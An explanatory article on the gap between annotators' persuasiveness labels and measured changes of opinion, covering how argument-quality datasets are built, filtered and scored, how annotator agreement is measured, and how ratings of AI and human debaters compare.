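# Persuasiveness labels and changed minds: what outside readers' judgements of debate text can show about persuasion

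## What persuasiveness labels and persuasion outcomes are

Researchers measure persuasion in two broad ways. They ask people, or more recently language models, to judge how persuasive a text is, or they record whether people who read the text changed their opinions or behaviour. Studies of argument, health campaigns and politics use both measures, as does newer research on AI-written text. Researchers often call both "persuasiveness", although the two can give different results.

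Persuasiveness labels and persuasion outcomes can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Someone writes on a debate forum that their town should turn down a new block of flats, and another user replies that more flats would hold down rents. Outside readers rate the reply 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and the original poster says it changed their view. Researchers then run a randomised experiment with several thousand people, in which half read the reply and half read an unrelated text. Support for the flats ends up one point higher on a 0-to-100 scale among those who read the reply.

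All three results can be true at once. The outside readers were judging a text. Some of them already wanted the flats and had no opinion to change, and others may have admired the reply but kept their own view. The poster is a single person who came to a forum to argue about the question. The experiment gives an average, which can hide large differences between readers. If the reply moved one reader in twenty by 20 points and the other nineteen not at all, the average change would be one point.

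A simple model of attitudes helps to explain why one text can do so much for one reader and so little for the next. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, describes a person's attitude towards something as a weighted sum:

Attitude = Σ vᵢ · wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the person's opinion of the thing on one count (the economy, say, or the environment), wᵢ is the weight they give that count, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the reply raises the poster's and another reader's opinions of the flats by 40 points each, on affordability alone. If the poster gives affordability half the weight, the poster's support rises by 20 points. If the other reader cares almost entirely about traffic and gives affordability a weight of 0.02, that reader's support rises by less than one point. Druckman adds that people tend to be harder to persuade the more certain they are of an opinion, though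 the evidence on how much harder is mixed. He also cites Coppock's finding that people of different parties, ages and levels of education often shift in the same direction and by about the same amount. These are group averages, so the poster may still differ from other readers of the same age and party.

### Persuasion, perceived and actual

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", in circumstances that leave the other person some freedom. McKenna (2025) explains this definition in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*. Someone who tries to persuade and fails has only attempted persuasion. A chance remark that changes someone's mind does not count, because persuasion is intentional. A speech that moves its audience in the opposite direction from the one intended has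 also failed, however large the change. The freedom condition separates persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation.

On this definition, persuasion requires a second person whose mind changes, so nobody can establish it from the text alone. That person is the persuadee, and a persuasion outcome is a recorded change in the persuadee's opinion, intention or behaviour after encountering the text. An annotator is a crowdworker or expert who scores, ranks or sorts texts. A persuasiveness label is the score, rank or category given by an annotator or by a model doing the same job. Labelling does not measure whether the annotator's own mind changed. One person can be both annotator and persuadee. If someone rates a message and also states an opinion before and after reading it, the rating is a label and the change in opinion is an outcome.

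Perceived persuasiveness, which communication researchers call perceived message effectiveness, is how persuasive people judge a text to be. Actual persuasiveness is how much a text changes opinion, intention or behaviour compared with not seeing it, or with seeing another text. Without that comparison, a text's effect can be overstated, because some people would have agreed with it anyway. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public up to October 2025, describes a propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which about 47% of people agreed with an article's thesis after reading it, as did roughly 24% of people who had read no article. The article's effect was therefore about 23 percentage points, which researchers running randomised experiments call an average treatment effect.

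A measure, whether a label or an outcome, is reliable to the extent that it gives the same answer when someone repeats it or brings in different raters, and valid to the extent that it captures what researchers use it to measure. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024), three crowdworkers compared each of 2,697 pairs of short texts, choosing the one with more persuasive language and indicating by how much. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the labels are fairly reliable. They are also plausibly valid as a measure of persuasive style, which is what Pauli and colleagues wanted to study; they state that they do not measure whether the persuasion succeeds. Using the same scores to predict changed minds would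 require separate evidence of validity, which hiring more annotators would not provide.

Labels can also be useful in a study of outcomes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), outside raters judged which side of an issue each paragraph took, which an outsider can tell by reading it. Another 7,996 readers then gave their own opinions, from 0 to 100, before and after reading. The researchers used the outside ratings only to decide which direction of opinion change counted as persuasion.

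### Four questions under one name

Dataset builders use "persuasiveness" to mean at least four things: whether the argument is good, whether the text uses persuasive techniques, whether the rater finds it convincing, and whether it changed someone's mind.

Argument quality has the longest theoretical history. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets and sorted them with a taxonomy whose three oldest branches come from argumentation theory. An argument has logical cogency if its premises are believable, bear on the conclusion and give it enough support. It has rhetorical effectiveness if it would persuade its target audience, through clear style, fitting tone, good order, the author's credibility and appeals to emotion. It has dialectical reasonableness if it helps to settle the disagreement, which includes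 dealing with counterarguments. The fourth branch covers the norms of democratic discussion, such as civility. Persuasive power is thus already one part of "quality". Romberg and colleagues found particular interest in that part, which they attribute partly to ready-made data from debate sites, where users rate each other's arguments.

Some researchers assess logic and rhetorical appeal separately. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranks 22 debaters on logic using an automated procedure based on formal argumentation theory, and on rhetorical appeal using crowdworkers' comparisons.

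Psychologists have sometimes treated persuasiveness labels and persuasion outcomes as the same thing. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, describes the standard way to create "strong" and "weak" arguments in experiments on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people think hard about a message. One group rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. A second group reads messages made from the high-rated and low-rated arguments and reports its thoughts. If the thoughts are mostly favourable, the arguments count as strong. O'Keefe objects that this definition identifies no feature of the text. It therefore gives a campaign designer no guidance on how to write a strong argument, except that people should react well to it.

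In practice, a message's persuasiveness also depends on more than the quality of its argument. O'Keefe's *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) notes that patients view an operation with a "90% survival rate" more favourably than one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases carry the same information. Quality still matters, though. O'Keefe's earlier reviews found that stating a conclusion clearly, spelling out the evidence and refuting counterarguments commonly make a message more persuasive.

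Annotators who label persuasion techniques look for features of the writing. The classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) looks for 23 techniques in six groups: justification, simplification, distraction, calls, manipulative wording and attacks on reputation. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) used detailed guidelines, live training and a curator for each language, but annotators still struggled with techniques such as deliberate vagueness, where they had to notice that something was missing. Even perfect technique labels would record only attempts to persuade, whether or not they worked. Pauli and colleagues' working definition counts such attempts as persuasion even when they fail, whereas O'Keefe uses the term only for attempts that succeed.

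The question "Do I find it convincing?" combines several questions. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, developed a nine-item scale of perceived persuasiveness from people's ratings of healthy-eating messages. Three items are about the rater ("This message causes me to make some changes in my behavior"), three are about the text (whether it is accurate, for example), and three are about its potential to influence users in general. Someone who already eats well could reasonably score a message high on accuracy and potential but low on the first three items. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* similarly distinguishes overall judgements of impact from judgements of particular attributes, but allows that the two may reduce to a single underlying impression. Noels and colleagues point out that a reader can rate a message as very persuasive in principle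 without changing their own view of the issue at all.

Only the last question is about an outcome. Noels and colleagues divide outcomes into changes in belief (what people accept as true), changes in attitude (how they feel about a policy, a person or a product), and changes in what people intend to do or actually do. Intentions are weaker evidence than actions, since people do not always do what they intend.

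*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the third and fourth questions. The study used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and award a mark called a delta to replies that change their view. Three older language models wrote new replies to the posts. Crowdworkers compared these with human replies that had earned a delta, and in 83% of cases they judged the AI reply more likely to change the poster's view. But the posts date from before 2016, years before the models existed, so no poster read an AI reply. The AI replies therefore had persuasiveness labels but, unlike the human replies, no persuasion outcomes. The wording of the crowdworkers' question ("more likely to change the opinion holder's view") makes the label sound like an outcome.

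All four answers can differ for a single text. In an invented appeal, a clean-water charity gives audited figures for what a well costs and how many people it serves, then asks how the reader can sleep while children drink from a ditch.

| Question | Who answers | Answer for this appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument good? | A specialist in argument analysis | Yes, the figure is sound and supports the request |
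| Does it use persuasive techniques? | An annotator with a list of techniques | One, an appeal to guilt |
| Do I find it convincing? | A crowdworker | Somewhat, 3 out of 5 |
| Did it change someone's mind? | Possible donors, compared with people who saw no appeal | In the wrong direction, as fewer of them gave |

The case in the last row is plausible. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations in which one participant tried to persuade another to give to charity. The records include the donations, so other researchers can compare technique labels directly with behaviour. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) did this by having three language models label every turn the persuaders took, using a list of 41 strategies in 11 categories. By the main model's labels, 32.7% of the conversations with an appeal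 to guilt ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of those without one. The strategy categories together accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in whether people gave.

Both numbers call for caution. Nobody assigned the strategies at random, and a persuader may well turn to guilt once the other person is refusing. The category labels are also broad. Appeals to norms and morality, for instance, appeared in 72% of the conversations, so that label does little to distinguish one conversation from another. Still, if technique labels were a good stand-in for persuasion, they would probably track it more closely than this.

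### Why researchers use labels anyway

The case for labels is mostly practical. Thomas and colleagues give three reasons why researchers often settle for perceived persuasiveness, and the first is time and money. To find out whether a message improves people's diets, researchers may need participants to keep detailed food diaries, which are tedious and often unreliable, whereas rating the message takes moments.

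Two of the studies above show the difference in scale. Pauli and colleagues used three annotators for each pair of texts. In the study of AI writing assistance, each of the 7,996 readers read four paragraphs from a pool of 800, plus one off-topic paragraph as a control, so each paragraph in the pool was read about 40 times. Even then, the researchers designed the experiment to compare groups of paragraphs, such as human and AI writing, rather than to score each paragraph. Labels can also be reused to train a model. Pauli and colleagues did this, and their model's predictions tracked the annotators' scores closely (a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect match). They could then use the model to score text from new language models without recruiting annotators for every comparison.

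The second reason is confounding. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, whether someone takes the bus after seeing a message about sustainable transport depends partly on the weather. A rating given on the spot avoids this problem, but only because it doesn't measure whether the person takes the bus. In a randomised comparison, the weather affects both groups alike, but the study needs enough people for chance differences between the groups to even out.

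The third reason is ethical. If a teacher sends motivating messages to half a class, the other half may lose out. The problem is worse when the text could do harm, as with propaganda or conspiracy theories, because a successful experiment will have misled some of its participants. Labelling still exposes human annotators to such texts, but it involves a handful of people who come to judge the text rather than thousands whom researchers are trying to convince.

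Automated methods can remove the human audience. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. They had the models talk to a second model playing the audience, and used an automated evaluator to count the attempts. Their results therefore describe how willing a model is to try, which they treat as a risk separate from how often it would succeed.

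## How outside readers' judgements become labels

Suppose researchers want a persuasiveness label for the reply about the new flats. The reply quotes the poster's worry that the main road already jams on school mornings, and answers that most of the tenants would walk to work. The writer mentions having driven a bus along that road for nine years before making the point about rents. A crowdworker can't read a whole thread for every text, so the researchers have to decide how much to show, what to ask and how to combine several people's answers into one number, and these decisions largely determine what the number means.

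### Choosing and trimming the text

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected comments from two debate websites and kept only those that answered the debate question directly, which excluded every reply to another user. Comments also had to be between 10 and 110 words long. After dropping debates they thought silly, such as Superman against Batman, they had 1,052 comments on 32 topics. Each topic is one side of one question, such as the "yes" side on compulsory physical education.

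Persing and Ng (2017), in *Lightly-Supervised Modeling of Argument Persuasiveness*, also avoided threads. They point out that readers often can't understand a reply without the comments before it, and that replies can turn into insults. Their 1,208 arguments come from 165 debates on the website of the International Debate Education Association. Each addresses a stated motion with a one-sentence assertion and a justification that averages about seven sentences.

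For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM had 280 people, mostly crowdworkers, write arguments. The contributors saw propositions such as "We should abolish capital punishment" and wrote one argument for and one against each, in 35 to 210 characters. This produced 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. Contributors earned a bonus if other crowdworkers later rated an argument highly. It is doubtful that these texts are attempts at persuasion on O'Keefe's definition, which requires an intention to influence someone's mind, because the writers had a stake only in the annotators' reactions.

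Annotators can see more context when they judge student essays. Carlile, Gurrapadi and colleagues (2018), in *Give Me More Feedback*, used 102 essays from a site where students practise persuasive writing for tests. The essays contained 185 major claims, 567 claims and 707 premises. Annotators read each whole essay before scoring these parts, and judged each part together with whatever directly supported or attacked it. But these essays answer a set question, such as whether schools should make music lessons compulsory, so the writers have no opponent.

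Half of Pauli and colleagues' source texts were news excerpts and headlines, and the other half came from real conversations and debates, including ChangeMyView, American presidential debates and the charity conversations that Wang and colleagues collected. Each source text was a passage of 75 to 300 characters. Annotators saw it next to a language model's rewrite of it, with no context for either.

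This last procedure would probably reduce the flats reply to a sentence or two about rents. It would leave out the poster's worry about traffic, anything the poster had conceded earlier in the thread, and the writer's nine years on the buses. In Druckman's terms, annotators couldn't know that the poster gives traffic most of the weight. They would judge the argument about rents, though the answer about traffic may have changed the poster's mind. Habernal and Gurevych begin with Aristotle's view that a good argument depends on the speaker and the context as well as the logic, but their annotators saw only the debate question, the side and the text of the argument.

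Researchers who want to study wording have a reasonable case for trimming, because annotators who know who wrote a text let the writer's reputation affect their ratings. The harm from losing context is hard to measure because nobody in these studies rated the same arguments with and without their threads. It may have affected one result from Pauli and colleagues. When their models rewrote ChangeMyView passages to sound more persuasive, the annotators' majority choices matched the intended direction no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon was the cause, but missing context could have had the same effect, since it is hard to tell whether a rewrite improves an answer without seeing what it answers.

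### The question and the possible answers

In Habernal and Gurevych's study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, saw two comments that took the same side of a question. They chose whether the first was more convincing than the second, less convincing or equally convincing, and then wrote a reason of 30 to 140 characters. They were instructed to be objective and not to judge whether the claims were true or express their own position.

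The workers' written reasons give some idea of what "convincing" means under those instructions. In one pair, a badly spelt comment attributes 112,000 deaths in 2011 to lack of physical activity, and the other comment complains about the children of rich parents. Four of the five workers preferred the first. They wrote that it used statistics or made a point about health, or that the second was harsh. None of them reported thinking differently about physical education. Since they had been told not to judge truth, an invented statistic could help a comment as much as a real one.

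*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) made the question more personal by asking annotators which of two texts "you find more convincing". It again allowed ties, and told annotators to ignore grammatical errors and truncated sentences.

Gretz and colleagues at IBM asked annotators a yes-or-no question: would they recommend that a friend use the argument "as is" in a speech on that side of the topic, regardless of their own opinion? The wording comes from an earlier IBM project, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which was partly about spoken uses of arguments. The IBM team expected efficiently phrased arguments to score higher and arguments with typos to score lower, and the results fit that expectation. On banning payday loans, "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" scored 1, the maximum. An argument for subsidising student loans, which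 contained the phrase "for reach excelent education", scored 0.05. Its errors would make it hard to use as is in a speech, but a reader who cared about student debt might still have taken the point.

Annotators were limited to yes or no because people use number scales differently, so one person might give a 4 where another would give a 3. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, add that people rarely see the steps on a scale as equal in size, so the average of a 2 and a 4 may not mean the same as a 3. They prefer comparing arguments in pairs, which doesn't require annotators to agree on what each number means.

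Rubrics also address the problem by attaching a description to each number. Persing and Ng gave two native English speakers a scale from 1 to 6. An argument earns a 5 or a 6 if it "would persuade most previously uncommitted readers", and a 6 only if it also has no flaws. A 4 could persuade some uncommitted readers. A 3 "might persuade readers who are already inclined to agree with it", and a 1 could persuade nobody, because it makes no clear argument.

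Under this rubric, annotators have to predict how other people with particular starting opinions would respond. They gave 44% of the arguments a 5 or a 6, so if their predictions were right, nearly half of the arguments on a debating website would win over most undecided readers. That seems very optimistic, and the dataset includes no reactions from undecided readers that could confirm it. The rubric also combines persuasiveness and clarity in one score. An argument for banning contact between teachers and pupils on social networks scored 2 because it could have been clearer, and someone who sees only the score can't distinguish it from a clear argument that fails to persuade.

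Carlile and colleagues used almost the same six descriptions, except that their top scores refer to "most readers", whether or not those readers have already made up their minds. They wanted to give students feedback, so their annotators also scored features such as eloquence, how specific a statement was and how well the evidence supported it. One premise, which linked poor primary education to illiteracy and slower national development, scored 4 out of 6 for persuasiveness. The annotators judged it eloquent and relevant but thin on substance, and did not mark it down for lacking supporting evidence. Across all the premises, persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.95 with "strength", a separate score for how well the premise contributes to persuasiveness on its own, so the two scores record nearly the same judgement.

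Pauli and colleagues were the most explicit about what the label leaves out, telling annotators that "the question is not whether the persuasion is successful on you or not". Annotators chose the text that "uses the most persuasive language" and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy, with no option to declare a tie. The guide's examples of what to look for included emotional appeals, loaded language, name-calling and exaggeration. Pauli and colleagues had named much the same devices in their instructions to the language models that rewrote the texts, so to some extent the annotators were spotting what the models had been told to add or remove. Annotators can agree on this more easily than on which text would change a mind.

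| Dataset | Size | What annotators decided | Annotators | How answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | 16,927 pairs made from 1,052 comments | Which comment is more convincing, or whether they are equal | Five crowdworkers per pair | An algorithm estimates the correct choice for each pair, and a second one ranks the comments |
| Persing and Ng | 1,208 arguments | Which of six descriptions fits, from persuading nobody to persuading most uncommitted readers | Two native English speakers | Average where their scores differ, rounded up |
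| Gretz and colleagues | 30,497 arguments | Whether to recommend the argument to a friend for a speech | Ten crowdworkers per argument | Share of yes answers, weighted by each annotator's reliability, or an estimated probability that yes is correct |
| Carlile and colleagues | 1,459 claims and premises in 102 essays | Which of six descriptions fits, up to persuading most readers | Two trained native English speakers | Discussion for 30 essays, one person's score for the rest |
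| Pauli and colleagues | 2,697 pairs of text and rewrite | Which text uses more persuasive language, and by how much | Three crowdworkers per pair, with arts or humanities degrees | Mean on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero option |

### Removing annotators and pairs

Some crowdworkers click at random, so every large project checks their work. Gretz and colleagues recruited from a group of 600 people who had done well on earlier tasks, and planted hidden test questions about which side an argument took. They excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong, which was typically 5% to 10% of the workers on a task. This seems a fair test because each question has a right answer, and someone who misses it probably hasn't read the text.

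Filters that depend on the judgement itself are more awkward. Habernal and Gurevych read the workers' reasons and rejected 1,161 submissions. Some workers had pasted the same reason repeatedly. Others had given their own opinion on the topic or argued with the comment. This broke the instructions, but a person might respond the same way to an argument addressed to them. Pauli and colleagues discarded and redid 15.9% of their annotations because the annotators had missed test questions or agreed too little with others who rated the same batch. They sent later batches to people who had performed well. Eighteen people supplied all the labels, and one of them completed 24 batches of 90 pairs each.

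Low agreement with other annotators is a sensible warning sign of careless work, but a careful annotator with unusual taste may also disagree with the rest. Excluding people for low agreement therefore removes evidence of how common unusual tastes are. Romberg and colleagues found three datasets whose creators had done this. Only 24 of the 103 datasets they reviewed include individual annotations, so for most of them nobody outside the project can check how divided the votes were.

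Researchers also discard some pairs. Habernal and Gurevych began with 16,927 pairs of comments and ran the votes through MACE, an algorithm that estimates how reliable each worker is and which answer is most likely correct. They dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain answers, leaving 16,081. For a stricter version of the dataset, they also dropped 3,289 pairs in which the two comments were estimated to be equally convincing, then about 1,100 pairs that created loops, in which comment A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The strict version has 11,650 pairs, nearly a third fewer than the original. Each pair has a winner, and together the pairs fit a single ranking from most to least convincing.

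The filter guarantees that the strict version fits a consistent ranking of arguments, so that consistency isn't evidence that readers share one. Gienapp and colleagues object that there was no earlier evidence that convincingness can be ranked this way. Habernal and Gurevych do have some evidence. When they built each topic's ranking starting from the pairs with the strongest support among reliable workers, they had to discard about 35 pairs per topic to avoid loops, compared with 60 when they started from the weakest pairs. This is what one would expect if most loops came from weakly supported pairs. But support can be weak because workers were careless or because readers really do differ, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Habernal and Gurevych call the single ranking a working hypothesis and released the fuller version too, so other researchers can undo the last two steps.

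Filtering can also make scores look more accurate in a test than they are. Gretz and colleagues tested their scores by showing pairs of arguments to seven new annotators and checking whether they preferred the higher-scoring one. They discarded any pair on which fewer than 70% agreed, which with seven voters means every 4–3 split. In one of these tests, that removed 27% of the pairs. As a hypothetical example, suppose annotators prefer the higher-scoring argument in 68 of 80 clear pairs, or 85%. If researchers had kept another 20 contested pairs, and the scores did no better than chance on them, the figure would be 78%.

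Even with the contested pairs removed, small differences in IBM's scores don't reliably predict which argument wins. When two arguments scored within 0.25 of each other on the scale from 0 to 1, the higher-scoring one won 66% of the time. It always won when the gap was more than 0.75, but fewer than 1% of pairs were that far apart.

### From votes to scores

Suppose the argument about rents has reached the end of IBM's process, and seven of its ten annotators would recommend it to a friend. A simple average gives 0.7. Gretz and colleagues instead weight each vote by the annotator's reliability, meaning how well that person's answers generally agree with other people's:

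Score = (sum of the reliabilities of those who said yes) / (sum of the reliabilities of all who voted)

If all ten are equally reliable, the score is still 0.7. If the seven who said yes have a reliability of 0.1 each and the three who said no have 0.2 each, it falls to 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. Gretz and colleagues also published a second set of scores from MACE, which assumes that each argument has a true answer, yes or no, and estimates the probability that it is yes. These scores cluster near 0 and 1, while the weighted averages are more spread out. The same ten votes can therefore give an argument a weighted average near 0.5 but a MACE score close to 0 or 1.

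Rounding can also hide disagreement between annotators. If one of Persing and Ng's annotators gives an argument a 3 and the other a 4, the published score is 4. That score means the argument could persuade some people who didn't already lean its way, although only one of the two annotators thought so.

Pairwise choices identify a winner and a loser, so giving each text a score takes a further step. Habernal and Gurevych used PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them. According to *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), they used MACE to turn the votes into labels, built a network from the labels, and used PageRank to turn the network into scores. A comment that loses to many others gets a high PageRank, so a higher score in this dataset means a less convincing comment.

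A more common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Gienapp and colleagues used to score 1,271 texts from debate websites. Their crowdworkers answered three separate questions about each pair, including "Which text would be more useful in a debate?" The model gives every text a positive number, its strength. If text A has strength a and text B has strength b, then

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

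Software then looks for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose that seven of ten annotators prefer the argument about rents (A) to an argument that new flats bring customers to local shops (B). With only this pair to fit, the best estimate of the probability is the observed share:

a / (a + b) = 0.7, so a / b = 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33

Researchers usually report the logarithms of the strengths, which turn ratios into differences. Here the difference is ln(2.33), or about 0.85.

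The model can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer B to a third argument, C. Then b / c = 1.5, and a / c = 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5. The model predicts that 3.5 / 4.5 of annotators, about 78%, would prefer A to C. Annotators therefore don't need to judge every pair, which would take 496 comparisons for 32 arguments and more than three million for all of IBM's arguments within each side of each topic. When Gienapp and colleagues tried their method on Habernal and Gurevych's data, scores based on 14% of the judgements had a correlation of 0.92 with scores based on the full set.

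The seven votes out of ten determine only the ratio between A's strength and B's. Strengths of 7 and 3 fit the votes perfectly, and so do 700 and 300. On the logarithmic scale, A could score 0.85 and B zero, or A 100.85 and B 100. All these choices give the same predictions, and the votes give no reason to prefer one. If researchers also tested the two arguments in an experiment, they might find that A moves support for the flats by four points and B by two, or that neither moves anyone and annotators simply thought A was better written. Either result is compatible with a 7–3 vote. Because the scale has no point that means "persuades nobody", an argument can score high even if neither it nor any of the arguments it was compared with persuades anyone.

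(Ten votes are also few. If annotators had no preference and chose at random, a split of 7–3 or wider, in one direction or the other, would turn up about a third of the time.)

Unanimous votes create a different problem. If all ten annotators prefer A, raising A's estimated strength always improves the model's fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Gienapp and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary text that, by definition, wins once and loses once against every real one. They give it a fixed strength, which also sets the scale. The scores are therefore relative to an anchor the researchers chose, even though they look absolute. If every text in the collection had been better by the same amount, annotators would have made the same choices between them and the scores would have been the same. So the clustering of scores around zero is not evidence that most of the texts were mediocre,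 although Gienapp and colleagues interpret it that way.

### Longer texts tend to win

Pauli and colleagues worried that annotators might use length as a shortcut for judging persuasiveness, so they prompted the language models to keep each rewrite about as long as the original. The instruction only partly worked, as the models still tended to write a little more when strengthening a text and to cut when toning one down. Across the finished dataset, the difference in length between the two texts had a rank correlation of 0.388 with the annotators' average score, so length alone can predict part of the label, though far from all of it.

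In *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky showed that length also helps predict convincingness labels, even for a method that never learns from the labels. In Gienapp and colleagues' data, the correlation between length and quality ranged from 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the question.

Gienapp and colleagues consider whether longer texts score higher because lazy annotators pick whichever text looks more substantial. They conclude that much of the correlation comes from very short texts that deserve their low scores, because it takes some words to make a claim and justify it. Their evidence is that the correlation falls to between 0.28 and 0.37 among texts of more than 100 words. Their explanation is plausible, but correlations generally shrink when researchers look at a narrower range, so the fall is weaker evidence than it seems. Gretz and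 colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 and concluded that length does not indicate quality, but their range was also narrow, since none of their arguments was longer than 210 characters.

Length might also help a text persuade, since an extra sentence can carry the evidence that changes someone's mind. Researchers can't tell from labels alone whether annotators are rewarding the evidence or the length. They could begin to find out by padding some texts with empty words, then testing whether new annotators judge the padded versions more persuasive than the originals and whether the padded versions also change more opinions.

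### What the final score estimates

A published label estimates how the kind of annotator who passed the filters would, on average, answer one question about one excerpt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two texts' logarithmic scores estimates the log odds that such an annotator would choose one text over the other. An IBM score estimates the weighted share of such annotators who would recommend the argument to a friend. Most of Carlile and colleagues' essays had only one scorer, so their labels estimate the average from a single person's judgement.

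Comparisons also rank texts only against others in the same pool. Habernal and Gurevych compared comments only within one side of one question, partly so that annotators' own opinions would not decide the result. Their ranking can order two arguments for school uniforms, but it doesn't show whether the best argument for uniforms is more convincing than the best one against them, or than a middling argument about spanking. In Pauli and colleagues' dataset, each score compares a text only with its own rewrite. A bland headline could therefore get a high score and a fiery speech a score below zero, if the model made the headline blander and the speech fierier.

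If the argument about rents scores 0.7 on IBM's scale, then about seven in ten of IBM's selected crowdworkers, after adjusting for their reliability, would recommend it to a friend who had already decided to speak in favour of the flats. Some of those seven might oppose the flats and still recommend the argument, because IBM told them to set their own opinions aside.

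## Disagreement among annotators and what averaging does to it

Three of the ten annotators in the flats example wouldn't recommend the argument about rents to a friend. They may have clicked carelessly, noticed a weak premise or not cared about rents. The score is 0.7 whatever their reasons. To learn more, researchers need to know how much annotators disagree across a collection of texts, and whether the disagreement follows a pattern.

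### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which annotators agree can mislead when most of the answers are the same. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the example of two people, Meg and Owen, who each label ten items as 0 or 1. They agree on six. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0s, so they would agree on between five and six items even if their labels had nothing to do with the items. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

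α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Meg and Owen disagree on 40% of the items, and chance would produce disagreement on about 44.2%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, so their agreement is barely better than chance.

Researchers can calculate alpha so that small disagreements on a rating scale count less than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, describe five people who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Most of their disagreements were only one step apart. Alpha is 0.76 if the calculation treats the ratings as ranks, but 0.48 if it treats them as unrelated categories. Anyone comparing two alphas needs to know which calculation produced each one.

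Researchers can also raise alpha by dropping items. *PVP* (2025) is a dataset of images meant to persuade people to follow short messages, with ratings from 0 to 10. People agreed relatively well about messages such as "Do not swim in deep water" and poorly about "Tell ROTC students they look cool". *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.151 for the original ratings. Alpha rose to 0.292 when researchers converted each person's ratings to yes or no, allowing for how that person used the scale, and to 0.500 when they kept only the images on which at least 75% of the votes matched. Like IBM's removal of contested pairs, this last step raised the figure by removing disputed items, without improving anyone's judgements.

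### Low agreement and a stable ranking

Individual annotators agreed almost as little in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Jordan Robinson and colleagues, August 2026), but the overall ranking of debaters changed little between groups of annotators.

The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems. The systems were built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model debated in three forms: alone, as a team of agents that drafted and selected replies, and as a team that could also search a database of political arguments. The debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, arguing from the left or the right as instructed.

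The researchers then recruited 3,234 crowdworkers, who each compared three pairs of excerpts from different debates. Speaker A argued from the same side of politics in both excerpts of a pair, and the crowdworkers chose which Speaker A "presented the more persuasive arguments" or declared a tie. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs. Alpha was 0.188 for their choices and 0.04 for how confident they felt.

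When Robinson and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices, all nine AI systems ranked above all 13 humans. They also made separate rankings for annotators grouped by politics, age and gender. The left-leaning annotators' ranking ordered 3% of the 231 pairs of debaters differently from the overall ranking, compared with 11% for the right-leaning annotators' ranking.

These comparisons overstate the stability somewhat, because each group's judgements also went into the overall ranking. Left-leaning annotators supplied about half of the judgements, so their ranking was bound to look similar. But right-leaning annotators supplied only 14%, and their ranking still put 89% of the pairs in the same order as the overall ranking. Unrelated rankings would match on about half. Even the ranking from the 58 annotators aged 70 or older, who made only 174 judgements, matched on 78%. The overall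 ranking looks stable, though comparing separate groups with each other would be a better test.

The formal scoring of the same debates produced a rather different order. It follows rules devised by the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken, under which debaters can make claims, ask for reasons, give reasons, ask questions, concede or retract. A debater wins when the opponent accepts the winner's opening claim or withdraws their own. The debate was a draw if neither had happened after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes in debates with a human.

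Robinson and colleagues ranked the debaters again using these wins, losses and draws. A student whom the crowdworkers had placed 15th came first, and humans took five of the top ten places. The crowdworkers' two favourites, the GPT-4o and Grok 3 teams with databases, fell to 13th and 14th. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 38% of pairs of debaters, so they were only moderately related.

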